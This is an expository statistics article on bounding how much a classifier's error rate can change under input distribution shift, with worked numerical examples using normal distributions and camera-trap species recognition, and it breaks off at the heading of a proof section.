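# Bounding how much a classifier's risk can change when its input distribution shifts

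## What does it mean for a classifier's risk to change when its inputs shift?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as the name of an animal. Its developers estimate how often it errs by running it on inputs whose labels they already know. The estimate holds for new inputs of the same kind, but in use the inputs often come from a different place or time, such as another hospital or season, and the error rate can then rise or fall. Statisticians use the term input distribution shift, or covariate shift, for a change in how often different inputs occur when the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Theorems bound how much the error rate can change in that case, and most of them combine a measure of the shift's size with some property of the classifier.

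Ecologists train classifiers to name the species in pictures from camera traps, which take a picture when something warm or moving passes. The inputs shift when ecologists put a camera at a new site. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real distribution shifts, lists illumination, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and how often each animal turns up as differences between cameras. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) studied 20 locations in the American Southwest with much the same species at each, so the task was to recognise familiar animals against a new background. The effect of a new site depends heavily on the model. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, compared four models on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. The best, which had seen no training data from those countries, named the species correctly in 90.1% of the images. The other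 three did so for between 53% and 56%.

### Loss, risk and risk change

A loss $\ell$ is a number that scores a prediction against the true label, with larger numbers for worse predictions. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. The choice of loss matters when predictions can be partly right. The global classifier SpeciesNet, one of the weaker models in the comparison by Fergus, named a species in only 57% of images and gave a coarser label, such as the genus or family, in most of the rest. Its error rate is 47% if an answer like "some kind of antelope" counts as wrong. A loss that gave partial credit for such answers would have a lower average on the same images.

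Call the input distribution on which the developers measured the risk the source distribution $P$, and the one to which the inputs have moved the target distribution $Q$. Hold the classifier $f$ fixed. Its pointwise risk at an input $x$ is the expected loss there, averaged over the label:

$$r(x) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), Y) \mid X = x].$$

Under the zero-one loss, $r(x)$ is the probability that the classifier is wrong at $x$. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1, because the same blurred shape may be a coyote on one occasion and a dog on another. The risk under $P$ is the average of $r$ over inputs from $P$, the risk under $Q$ is the average over inputs from $Q$, and the risk change is the difference:

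$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_Q[r(X)] - \mathbb{E}_P[r(X)].$$

Both averages must use the same loss. Fergus reports a macro-F1 (a score averaged over species) of 0.995 for the best model on its validation images and an accuracy (averaged over images) of 0.901 on the African test images. Subtracting one from the other does not give a risk change because they are different metrics.

There is a second way to write $\Delta$. Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of $P$ and $Q$, and let the density ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ express how much more common an input has become. Multiplying and dividing by $p$ inside the target average gives $\mathbb{E}_Q[r] = \mathbb{E}_P[w\,r]$, an identity that *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) calls a classic trick. Hence

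$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_P[(w(X) - 1)\, r(X)].$$

The risk rises when inputs on which the classifier does badly become more common. The identity holds only if every input in the target had some chance of occurring in the source, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. If it never snowed at the old camera sites, reweighting the old pictures cannot reveal the error rate on snow.

### A running example

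A one-dimensional case allows an exact calculation of everything. Let $P$ be the standard normal distribution on the line, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $Q$ be the same distribution moved right by 0.5. The reader may think of $x$ as the darkness of a picture, in standard deviations from the average at the old site, and of the new site as a shadier one. Let the pointwise risk be

$$r(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-2}{s}\right),$$

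where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The classifier is reliable on bright pictures and hopeless on very dark ones, and it passes through an error probability of one half at $x = 2$. The width $s$ sets how abruptly this happens: the risk climbs from 0.16 to 0.84 between $2-s$ and $2+s$. A small $s$ means a sharp classifier. As $s$ shrinks to 0 the risk turns into a step, and the inputs above 2 form a hard error set, on which the classifier is always wrong.

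Let $Z$ be a standard normal variable independent of $X$. Then $r(x)$ is the probability that $sZ < x-2$, so the average of $r(X)$ is the probability that $X - sZ > 2$. If $X$ is normal with mean $m$ and variance 1, then $X - sZ$ is normal with mean $m$ and variance $1+s^2$, and the average risk is $\Phi\big((m-2)/\sqrt{1+s^2}\big)$. Setting $m=0$ gives the source risk, and $m=0.5$ gives the target risk.

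For the hard error set, the risk rises from 0.0228 to 0.0668, so $\Delta = 0.0441$ (rounding explains the last digit). For $s=1$, it rises from 0.0786 to 0.1444, so $\Delta = 0.0658$. The smoother classifier has the larger absolute change, although the sharp one's error rate almost triples. The density ratio is $w(x) = e^{x/2 - 1/8}$. It equals 2.40 at the boundary $x=2$ and grows without limit further to the right, where the classifier is most likely to be wrong.

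### What changed labels would add

All of this assumes that labels given inputs stay the same. If they do not, the pointwise risk itself has two versions, $r_P$ with the source's labels and $r_Q$ with the target's. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split the total change in performance exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P] = \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[r_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q - r_P].$$

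The bracketed expression is $\Delta$. The last term is the change in pointwise risk due to changes in labelling, averaged over the target inputs. If a change in labelling raised the error probability by 0.02 at every input, the total change in the example with $s=1$ would be 0.0858 instead of 0.0658. The last term can also be negative and cancel $\Delta$, so a steady overall error rate does not prove that the input shift was harmless.

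Limits on $\Delta$ do not bound that last term, which may well be the larger one. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that changes in the labels given the inputs ("concept shift") were the main contributor to lost performance across a wide range of real examples. Camera traps are a borderline case. A new mix of species is a pure input shift if every picture clearly shows which animal it is, because there may be more zebra pictures but each is as certainly a zebra as before. If the pictures are blurred, the labels given the inputs can change too, since a shape that was usually a coyote at the old site may usually be a dog at the new one.

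*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) points out that the assumption can be checked only on inputs that occur under both distributions, since those are the only inputs whose labels can be compared across the two. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) adds that where the target has inputs the source never produced, the source's label probabilities are undefined, so the label term above can take any value. Chen and Xia therefore match each target input with nearby source inputs and compare the labels of the matched pairs.

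### Measuring the size of a shift

To bound the effect of a shift we don't fully know, we need a measure of how far $Q$ is from $P$. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) collects ten such measures, five of which are relevant here.

| Measure | Formula | Reading | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\sup_A \lvert Q(A)-P(A)\rvert = \tfrac12\int \lvert q-p\rvert\,dx$ | The largest gap between the two probabilities of any one set of inputs | 0.197 |
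| KL divergence | $\int q \log (q/p)\,dx$ | The average of $\log w$ over target inputs | 0.125 |
| Chi-squared divergence | $\int (q-p)^2/p\,dx$ | The variance of $w$ over source inputs | 0.284 |
| Hellinger distance | $\big[\tfrac12\int(\sqrt q-\sqrt p)^2dx\big]^{1/2}$ | 0 for equal distributions, 1 for distributions with no overlap | 0.175 |
| Wasserstein distance | $\inf \mathbb{E}\,\lVert X-X'\rVert$ over all pairings of $X\sim P$ with $X'\sim Q$ | The least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn $P$ into $Q$ | 0.5 |

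Gibbs and Su define the Hellinger distance without the factor ½, which would change 0.175 to 0.248. They also warn that authors disagree on the order of the arguments in the chi-squared divergence, but the order makes no difference for two normals of equal variance.

For such a pair, with means $\delta$ apart and variance 1, the KL divergence is $\delta^2/2$ and the squared Hellinger distance is $1-e^{-\delta^2/8}$. The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the density ratio $w$ under $P$. The average of $w^2$ under $P$ is $e^{\delta^2}$, so for $\delta = 0.5$ the variance is $e^{0.25}-1 = 0.284$. For total variation, *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) uses the fact that the two densities cross exactly once, halfway between the means. The set whose probability differs most between the two distributions is everything to the right of 0.25, and the difference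 is $\Phi(0.25)-\Phi(-0.25) = 0.197$. The Wasserstein distance is 0.5, because moving every point by 0.5 turns one distribution into the other, and no plan with a smaller average move can shift the mean that far.

Nielsen and Okamura (2022), in *On the f-divergences between densities of a multivariate location or scale family*, show that measures of this density-comparing type depend only on the distance between the means in standard deviations, whatever the number of dimensions. (One entry in their table of formulas, $1-e^{-\delta^2/2}$ for chi-squared, must be a slip. It would give 0.118 here, less than the KL divergence, and *Detecting weighted hidden cliques* (2025) lists the standard result that chi-squared is never the smaller of the two. Their own general formula, a line further on, gives 0.284.)

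Unlike the other measures, the Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the inputs lie. If the standard deviation of both distributions shrinks to 0.01 and the move remains 0.5, the Wasserstein distance stays at 0.5, while total variation rises to practically 1, its maximum, and the KL divergence rises to 1,250. Moving every input slightly can therefore cause a large shift in total variation and KL divergence but a modest one in Wasserstein distance.

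How much a nudge matters depends on how steep the risk is. The input gradient $\nabla r(x)$ is the derivative of $r$ with respect to the input, and its norm is the rate at which the risk climbs when $x$ moves in the worst direction. It has nothing to do with the gradient used in training, which is a derivative with respect to the network's weights. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest rate anywhere,

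$$L = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{\lvert r(x)-r(y)\rvert}{\lVert x-y\rVert},$$

and for a smooth $r$ it equals the largest gradient norm. In the running example the slope peaks at $x=2$ with the value $1/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$, which is 0.399 for $s=1$, 3.99 for $s=0.1$, and infinite for the hard error set. Few inputs sit near the peak. With $s=1$ the average slope under $P$ is only 0.104, about a quarter of the Lipschitz constant.

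### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The change in risk for one known shift, $\Delta$, is a single number with a definite sign. We can compute it as above if we know both $r$ and $Q$, or measure the new risk directly if we have enough labelled pictures from the new site.

Often we know, or can guess, only the size of the shift, so we ask how large the risk could get over all shifts of that size. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines the worst-case risk as the supremum of $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$ over a set of distributions around $P$. A certificate is a computed upper bound on the worst-case risk, a number $C(\rho)$ such that the risk stays below $C(\rho)$ for every $Q$ within distance $\rho$ of $P$. The worst-case risk can be far from the risk under a particular shift. If the standard normal moves left by 0.5 instead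 of right, so that the pictures become brighter, all five distances are the same as for the move to the right, but the risk with the hard error set falls from its unshifted value of 0.0228 to 0.0062. A bound that depends only on the size of the shift must still cover the move to the right and any worse shift of that size.

We can also measure how much the risk varies over a family of shifts, each with some probability. If the shift is equally likely to be to the left or to the right, the target risk is 0.0062 or 0.0668, with a mean of 0.0365 and a standard deviation of 0.0303. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example, in which one general-purpose model, BioCLIP 2, was tested at 546 camera traps without any site-specific training. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 cameras and was between 50%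 and 80% at another 162. Input shift probably doesn't explain all of this variation, because the list of candidate species also differed from camera to camera. The spread would still matter to an ecologist about to install one more camera, while a ranger who must rely on every camera would care about the worst accuracy among them.

### Valid, vacuous and tight bounds

An upper bound $B$ on the risk change is valid if $\Delta \le B$ in every case that meets its assumptions. A valid bound is easy to find, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%, so $\Delta$ is at most 1 minus the source risk, or 0.977 for the hard error set. A bound no better than this is vacuous. Bounds for large networks can easily be vacuous. Weber and colleagues presented their 2022 certificates for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the first non-vacuous ones at that scale.

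The tightness ratio is the true risk change divided by the bound, $\Delta/B$. For a valid bound and a positive change, it lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 when the bound is exact. In the running example, the ratio is $0.0441/0.977 = 0.045$ for the trivial bound and would be 0.88 for a bound of 0.05. Mathematicians often call a bound tight in a weaker sense, meaning that some case attains it. The trivial bound is tight in this sense because a target distribution lying entirely above 2 brings the error rate to 100%, but for the move of 0.5 the bound is more than 20 times the true change.

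## How far can the risk move when only the loss and the size of the shift are known?

The density ratio $w$ averages 1 over the source, because $\mathbb{E}_P[w] = \int q\,dx = 1$. The formula $\Delta = \mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)\,r]$ is therefore a covariance:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Cov}_P(r, w).$$

A classifier with the same error probability at every input therefore has the same risk under any input shift. If we know only the size of the shift, we can still bound the covariance, and the bound depends on how we measure the size.

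### Total variation

Write the risk change as $\int r\,(q-p)\,dx$. Since $r$ lies between 0 and 1, the integral is largest when $r$ equals 1 wherever $q > p$ and 0 everywhere else, and it then equals the total variation distance. Hence

$$|\Delta| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

or $M$ times as much for a loss between 0 and $M$. In the running example with the hard error set, the bound is 0.197 and the true change is 0.044. The bound would be exact for a classifier that fails on every picture darker than 0.25, which is 40% of the source pictures. The classifier in the example fails on 2.3% of them. Total variation gives both classifiers the same bound, because the bound makes no use of how often they err.

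### The variance of the loss

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a covariance by the two standard deviations, and the variance of $w$ under $P$ is the chi-squared divergence. So

$$|\Delta| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_P(r)\;\chi^2(Q\Vert P)}.$$

For the hard error set, $r$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{0.0228 \times 0.9772} = 0.149$ and $w$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{0.284} = 0.533$. The bound is their product, 0.079.

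Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality when one variable is a straight-line function of the other, which tells us how to build the worst target distribution. Let $d = \sqrt{\chi^2}$ and take the density ratio

$$w^*(x) = 1 + d\,\frac{r(x) - \mathbb{E}_P[r]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_P(r)}}.$$

The density ratio of the worst shift averages 1, has variance $d^2$, and has a covariance with $r$ equal to the bound. It cannot be negative, so $d$ can be at most the standard deviation of $r$ divided by $\mathbb{E}_P[r] - \min r$. For the hard error set that limit is 6.55, far above the actual $d$ of 0.533. The worst shift makes every picture the classifier gets wrong 4.49 times as common and every other picture 0.92 times as common, which raises the error rate to 10.2%.

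The true change in risk equals the bound times the correlation between $r$ and $w$, since a covariance divided by two standard deviations is a correlation. For the move to the right by 0.5, the correlation is 0.55. The density ratio varies a good deal among the pictures that the classifier gets right, which adds to the chi-squared divergence without changing the risk. For the move to the left, the correlation is −0.21. For the smoother classifier with $s=1$, the bound is 0.0692 and the true change is 0.0658, a tightness ratio of 0.95. Its risk and the density ratio both curve upward over most of the source pictures, so one is nearly a linear function of the other.

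The bound uses $\mathrm{Var}_P(r)$, the variance of the error *probability*, but a test set with one label per picture gives the variance of the loss itself, which is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ for an error rate $\varepsilon$. The variance of the loss is larger by $\mathbb{E}_P[r(1-r)]$, the part due to chance in the labels. With $s=1$ the two variances are 0.0169 and 0.0725, and using the larger one raises the bound from 0.069 to 0.143. The larger bound also holds for shifts that change the labels given the inputs, provided we measure the divergence between the distributions of labelled pictures. To use the smaller bound, we need either several labels per picture or some other limit on how much $r$ varies, such as a limit on its gradient.

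The same inequality applies when the source losses are reweighted by an estimated density ratio. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) bounds the resulting bias by the root mean squared error of the ratio times the root mean square of the loss. For the hard error set, the root mean square of the loss is 0.151, so a ratio with a root mean squared error of 0.1 could bias the risk estimate by up to 0.015, a third of the change the reweighting is meant to detect.

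### The KL divergence

The bound for KL divergence starts from a formula of Donsker and Varadhan. For any $\lambda > 0$, consider the distribution $Q_\lambda$ whose density ratio to $P$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. The KL divergence from $Q$ to $Q_\lambda$ works out as $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \log \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda r}]$, and it cannot be negative. Rearranging gives

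$$\Delta \le \inf_{\lambda>0} \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P) + \log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda(r-\mathbb{E}_P[r])}\big]\Big).$$

If we know only that $r$ lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the logarithm by $\lambda^2/8$. The best choice is then $\lambda = \sqrt{8\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which gives the bound $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, known as Pinsker's inequality. In the running example this bound is 0.25, which is looser than the bound from total variation itself.

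Keeping the actual loss does much better. For a hard error set with source error rate $\varepsilon_P$, minimising over $\lambda$ shows that a higher target error rate $\varepsilon_Q$ must satisfy

$$\varepsilon_Q \log\frac{\varepsilon_Q}{\varepsilon_P} + (1-\varepsilon_Q)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon_Q}{1-\varepsilon_P} \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P).$$

With $\varepsilon_P = 0.0228$ and a divergence of 0.125, the risk after the shift is at most 0.130. This is an increase of at most 0.107, less than half of what Pinsker's inequality allows.

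### The Hellinger certificate

Weber and colleagues used the Hellinger distance because it lets them treat distributions as vectors. Let $P$ and $Q$ have densities $p$ and $q$, and define the inner product of two functions as the integral of their product. Then $\sqrt p$ and $\sqrt q$ have length 1, and their inner product is $1 - H^2$, where $H$ is the Hellinger distance. The average of a function $f$ under $P$ is the inner product of $\sqrt p$ with $f\sqrt p$.

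Now take the three vectors $\sqrt q$, $\sqrt p$ and $f\sqrt p$ and put all their inner products into a 3×3 table, called a Gram matrix. Its determinant is the squared volume of the box that the vectors span, so it cannot be negative. The only unknown entry is the inner product of $\sqrt q$ with $f\sqrt p$. The determinant is a quadratic in that entry, and the condition confines it to an interval between two roots. For $f \ge 0$, Cauchy–Schwarz then turns the lower end of the interval into a lower limit on $\mathbb{E}_Q[f]$. Choosing $f = M - \ell$ turns this into an upper limit on the average loss. For every $Q$ within Hellinger distance $\rho$ of $P$,

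$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + 2C_\rho\sqrt{V} + \rho^2(2-\rho^2)\left[M - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] - \frac{V}{M-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]}\right],$$

where $V$ is the variance of the loss under $P$ and $C_\rho = (1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}$. For the error rate it simplifies to

$$\varepsilon_Q \le \varepsilon_P + 2C_\rho\sqrt{\varepsilon_P(1-\varepsilon_P)} + \rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2\varepsilon_P).$$

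Define two angles by $\sin^2\alpha = \varepsilon_P$ and $\cos\theta = 1-\rho^2$. The right-hand side of the formula is then $\sin^2(\alpha+\theta)$. The shift rotates $\sqrt p$ by an angle $\theta$, and in the worst case it rotates straight towards the errors. Some distribution in the ball attains this worst case, so the certificate for the error rate is exact over the set of all distributions in the ball. The proof requires $\rho^2 \le 1 - \sqrt{\varepsilon_P}$, which means that $\alpha+\theta$ is at most a right angle. When it equals a right angle, the bound reaches 100%.

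In the running example, $\rho = 0.175$ and the certificate guarantees a target error rate of at most 0.152, a rise of at most 0.129. The table below compares the bounds for the hard error. The last column gives the factor by which the share of misclassified pictures grows in the worst case.

| Measure of shift | Bound on $\Delta$ | Highest error rate | Tightness ratio | Errors more common by a factor of |
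|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, by Pinsker | 0.250 | 0.273 | 0.18 | not attained |
| Total variation | 0.197 | 0.220 | 0.22 | 9.7 |
| Hellinger | 0.129 | 0.152 | 0.34 | 6.7 |
| KL, with the actual loss | 0.107 | 0.130 | 0.41 | 5.7 |
| Chi-squared | 0.079 | 0.102 | 0.55 | 4.5 |
| True change | 0.044 | 0.067 | 1 | 2.9 |

Chi-squared gives the best bound here because it weights large density ratios most heavily, and the worst case for a rare error requires a large ratio. For a bigger shift, the same weighting makes the bound too large. If the mean moves by 2 instead of 0.5, the error rate rises to exactly one half and $\Delta = 0.477$. The chi-squared divergence is then $e^4 - 1 = 53.6$ and the bound is 1.09, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot change by more than 1. The Hellinger, total variation and KL bounds are 0.747, 0.683 and 0.668. All four bounds are valid, so anyone who knows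 several divergences can use the smallest bound.

In practice we know the mean and variance of the loss only from a sample. Weber and colleagues add a margin for each, using Hoeffding's inequality for the mean and a result of Maurer and Pontil for the standard deviation. For a loss between 0 and 1, a sample of $n$ and a failure probability $\delta$, the margins are $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$ and $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/(n-1)}$. With 10,000 pictures and 99% confidence they are 0.016 and 0.033. If the sample happens to match the true mean and variance, the limit on the target error rate goes up from 0.152 to 0.182. With 2,000 pictures it goes up to 0.219. (The printed corollary seems to lack the margin for the mean in one place, since at $\rho = 0$ it would put the true risk below the sample mean with 99% probability. The figures here include it.)

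### Tests on trained networks

The certificate uses only the network's losses, so it does not take more computation as the network becomes more complex. This let Weber and colleagues apply it in 2022 to EfficientNet-B7, then a leading image classifier, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They also certified a smaller image network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes) and two language models, BERT on 2,000 Yelp reviews and DeBERTa on 10,000 sentence pairs. All the certificates hold with 99% probability.

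They describe these certificates as non-vacuous, which is easy to achieve with this formula because, apart from the sampling margins, the limit stays below 100% at every radius the theorem allows. How fast the limit rises matters more. For a classifier that errs on 15% of source images, the limit is 26% at a Hellinger distance of 0.1, 54% at 0.3 and 81% at 0.5, and it reaches 100% at 0.78.

To compare the certificates with actual errors, Weber and colleagues drew 100,000 random changes in the mix of classes for CIFAR-10 and Yelp. They subsampled some classes, removed others and added classes that the classifier had never seen. For such a shift, the Hellinger distance follows from the class proportions. The measured errors stayed well within the certified limits. The covariance formula explains much of the gap. A new mix of classes makes errors more common only to the extent that they cluster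 in certain classes, while the worst-case distribution in the ball puts extra weight on individual misclassified examples. The team adds that the random draws may have missed the worst mix.

The certificate came much closer on coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The training images show the digits 0 to 4 in green and 5 to 9 in red, and the test images swap the colours. A classifier trained to tell the two groups apart learns to use colour, so it is perfect on the training images and fails on the test images. The researchers mixed the two sets, with a share $\gamma$ from training, and found the certificate "quite tight". The training and test images do not overlap, so the squared Hellinger distance between the training images and the mixture is $1-\sqrt\gamma$. With this distance and a source error of zero, the certificate equals exactly $1-\gamma$, which is also the true error rate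 of a classifier that fails on every recoloured digit. The experiment is therefore an instance of the worst case, so it is little evidence of how tight the certificate is for ordinary shifts.

The last test compared the Hellinger certificate with two based on the Wasserstein distance. The certificate of Cranko and colleagues (2021) needs the Lipschitz constant of the model, and that of Sinha and colleagues (2018) needs the Lipschitz constant of the model's gradient. Neither could handle the large networks, so the comparison used two Gaussian clusters in the plane, small smooth networks and a shift that moved every point by the same vector. The certificate of Sinha and colleagues quickly became vacuous as the shift grew, and both Wasserstein certificates loosened as the networks became wider or deeper. The Hellinger certificate hardly changed with the network. But the clusters had a standard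 deviation of 1 and overlapped heavily with their shifted copies. With much narrower clusters, the Hellinger distance would have been close to 1, where the certificate is vacuous.

### What has improved since 2022

The certificate for the error rate is already exact over the whole Hellinger ball, so a better one must add information about the shift or measure its size differently. Some later work uses the formula unchanged. For example, *C-RAG* (2024) applies it to language models that look up documents before they answer, and certifies how often they produce bad output when the distribution of queries shifts.

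*Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) computes the worst-case risk over density ratios that satisfy a size limit and also rise along a given ordering of the inputs. Knowing the direction of the shift helps more in some cases than in others. If an ecologist knows that pictures become relatively more common the darker they are, the chi-squared bound stays at 0.079, because the worst-case density ratio for the hard error set already rises this way, from 0.92 up to the boundary to 4.49 beyond it. If she knows instead that the new site favours brighter pictures throughout, the ratio falls as the risk rises, so their covariance cannot be positive and the risk cannot increase.

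The same paper covers the case where the density ratio has an upper limit. If no input becomes more than $\Gamma$ times as common, then $\mathbb{E}_P[w\,r] \le \Gamma\,\mathbb{E}_P[r]$, so the risk grows at most $\Gamma$-fold. If $\Gamma$ were 3 in the example, the error rate could not exceed 0.068, which is a strong bound for a rare error. But no such $\Gamma$ exists for the example's normal distributions, because their density ratio grows without limit.

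*Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) handles data spread over many owners by reweighting whole clients, such as hospitals, instead of single inputs. It measures the model's loss at each of $K$ clients and finds the worst weighted average whose weights stay close to equal. The resulting bound applies to a new population of clients. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) returns to using a certified Lipschitz constant and a limit on how far probability mass has moved, so it needs more than black-box access to the model.

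### The smallest shift that does damage

All these bounds need a radius, and someone has to choose it. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors*, describe the dilemma: a small ball may leave out the true distribution, and a large one gives a limit far above the true cost. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, turn the question round. They fix the highest risk $y$ that a user would tolerate and compute the smallest KL divergence that could produce it:

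$$I_y(P) = \inf_Q\{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[r]\ge y\} = \sup_{\lambda}\{\lambda y - \log \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda r}]\}.$$

They call it the stability of the system. The second form is the Donsker–Varadhan formula again, and it reduces a search over distributions to a search over one number. The distribution that reaches the threshold with the smallest shift is the exponential tilt $Q_\lambda$, which gives more weight to inputs with higher risk.

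Suppose the ecologist can tolerate an error rate of 5%. For the hard error set, the smallest divergence that produces this rate is 0.0125, so no input shift with a smaller divergence can raise the error rate to 5%. If the pictures only get darker, the mean has to move by 0.355 before the error rate reaches 5%, and the divergence is then 0.063, about five times the minimum. Stability, the minimum divergence, is therefore a safe figure but a pessimistic one for shifts that do not concentrate on the inputs the classifier gets wrong.

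Its main use may be to compare models. Namkoong and colleagues trained two classifiers, one with gradient-boosted trees and one with a random forest, on data from 2015 to predict whether a person uses healthcare. Their accuracies were nearly identical on held-out 2015 data but diverged sharply over the following years. A measure that depends on how the high losses are distributed might distinguish two such models when an average over the 2015 data could not.

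Estimating stability gets harder as the threshold rises, because the estimate depends increasingly on rare, high losses. For losses with a gamma-like tail, Namkoong and colleagues prove that the best possible estimation error shrinks with sample size $n$ at a rate of roughly $n^{-1/2}$ only while the threshold is below about twice the average loss. At four times the average, it shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of 4. This slowdown doesn't occur for an error probability, which is bounded, although a test set with only a few errors still provides little information about the rare cases.

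### All sufficiently diverse distributions

Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, avoid the choice of a source distribution. They fix a bounded domain of inputs and consider every distribution on it whose entropy is at most $\gamma$ below that of the uniform distribution $u$. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the uniform one has the most. The entropy gap of $Q$ equals $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert u)$, so this set is a KL ball around $u$ and the bound for error rates applies to it. If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate under the uniform distribution, their simplified version reads

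$$\max_Q \mathbb{E}_Q[r] \le \min\left\{\frac{\gamma + \log 2}{-\log \varepsilon},\; \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{2}}\right\}.$$

For an error rate of 0.001 and an entropy gap of 1, the first expression gives $1.693/6.908 = 0.245$, and the second, which comes from Pinsker's inequality, gives 0.708. The exact worst case is 0.221, which the full theorem also yields with a well-chosen free parameter. So a classifier that fails on one input in a thousand can fail on more than one in five under a distribution that is still fairly diverse.

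A uniform distribution over 37% of the domain has an entropy gap of 1. If the classifier is wrong on a thousandth of the domain, and all of those errors fall within that 37%, its error rate is only 0.27%. The worst-case distribution with the same gap puts 22% of its probability on the misclassified thousandth and spreads the rest evenly over the remaining domain, which raises the error rate to 22%. A limit on the entropy gap allows this concentration because the even spread elsewhere keeps the total entropy high enough.

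There is no guarantee once $\gamma$ exceeds $-\log\varepsilon$, which is 6.9 here. Entropy gaps add up over independent coordinates, so 100 coordinates with a gap of 0.07 each are enough to exceed this limit. The guarantee also requires a risk measured on uniformly distributed inputs, which few people have. Loukas and colleagues allow for a different source distribution by adding $\int |u-p|\,dx$ to the risk. This is twice the total variation distance and twice what is needed, because the integral counts both the probability gained and the probability lost, and only one of these can raise the risk.

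### Estimating the size of the shift

The ecologist wants to estimate the radius from a folder of unlabelled pictures from the new site. Computing the total variation or Hellinger distance directly between two samples of pictures does not work, because finite samples of detailed photographs have no picture in common. Both distances are therefore 1 even if the samples come from the same camera.

Even a more sophisticated test on 1,000 pictures cannot put an upper limit below 1 on the total variation distance without assumptions about the densities, such as smoothness. If $Q$ picks at random from a fixed set of a billion pictures drawn from $P$, a sample of 1,000 from $Q$ will almost certainly contain no repeats and look just like a sample from $P$. Yet if $P$ is continuous, the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is 1. Weber and colleagues called estimating such divergences from realistic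 data largely an open problem.

Lower limits on the total variation distance are much easier to get, because if any classifier's error rate differs by 0.2 between two distributions, the distance between them is at least 0.2. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, use this to compare real images and their labels with labelled images from generative models. For each generator, they took the largest difference in error rate over 36 classifiers, using about 5,000 generated images. On CIFAR-10, the lower limit was 0.77 for a variational autoencoder, whose images are blurry, and only 0.03 for the best of three other generators.

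A small gap does not prove that two distributions are close. In DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, the largest class makes up 67% of the real data and a seventh of the generated data. That difference alone puts the distance above 0.5, but the largest gap for any of the classifiers was 0.40. In the running example, the classifier with the hard error set would have a gap of 0.044, while the distance is 0.197. The gap would equal the distance only for a classifier that failed on exactly the pictures darker than 0.25, or on exactly the others.

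A certificate needs an upper bound. *Finite-Probe Total-Variation Certificates for Finite-Basis Drifting Models* (2026) derives one from held-out data for a special class of generative models, with an explicit rule for when to give no answer. The user must supply a bound on the distance between the true densities and the method's approximations of them. Without that bound, the output is, in the paper's words, "a sensitivity analysis, not an unconditional full-distribution certificate".

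## How does the size of the gradient limit the spread of the loss?

The chi-squared bound requires the variance of the pointwise risk $r$ over the source inputs, which is hard to measure with one label per picture. A limit on how steeply $r$ changes between inputs is another way to bound that variance. If $r$ is nearly flat and the source inputs lie close together, $r$ varies little across them.

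The Poincaré inequality puts a number on this. A distribution $P$ satisfies it with constant $C$ if every smooth function $f$ obeys

$$\mathrm{Var}_P(f) \le C\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2\big],$$

and the smallest such $C$ is the Poincaré constant of $P$. It depends on the source distribution and not on the classifier. The inequality averages the squared gradient over the source inputs, so a steep place matters only in proportion to how many inputs fall there.

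In *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models*, Tam, Liu and colleagues (2026) require $f$ to be smooth only in the sense that it has a generalised derivative with a finite mean square, so $f$ may have kinks but not jumps. They use the inequality in the opposite direction, to show that a model which turns Gaussian noise into widely spread outputs must have a large gradient. Similarly, if a classifier's risk varies a lot over the source, the risk must be steep somewhere.

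### A proof for the normal distribution

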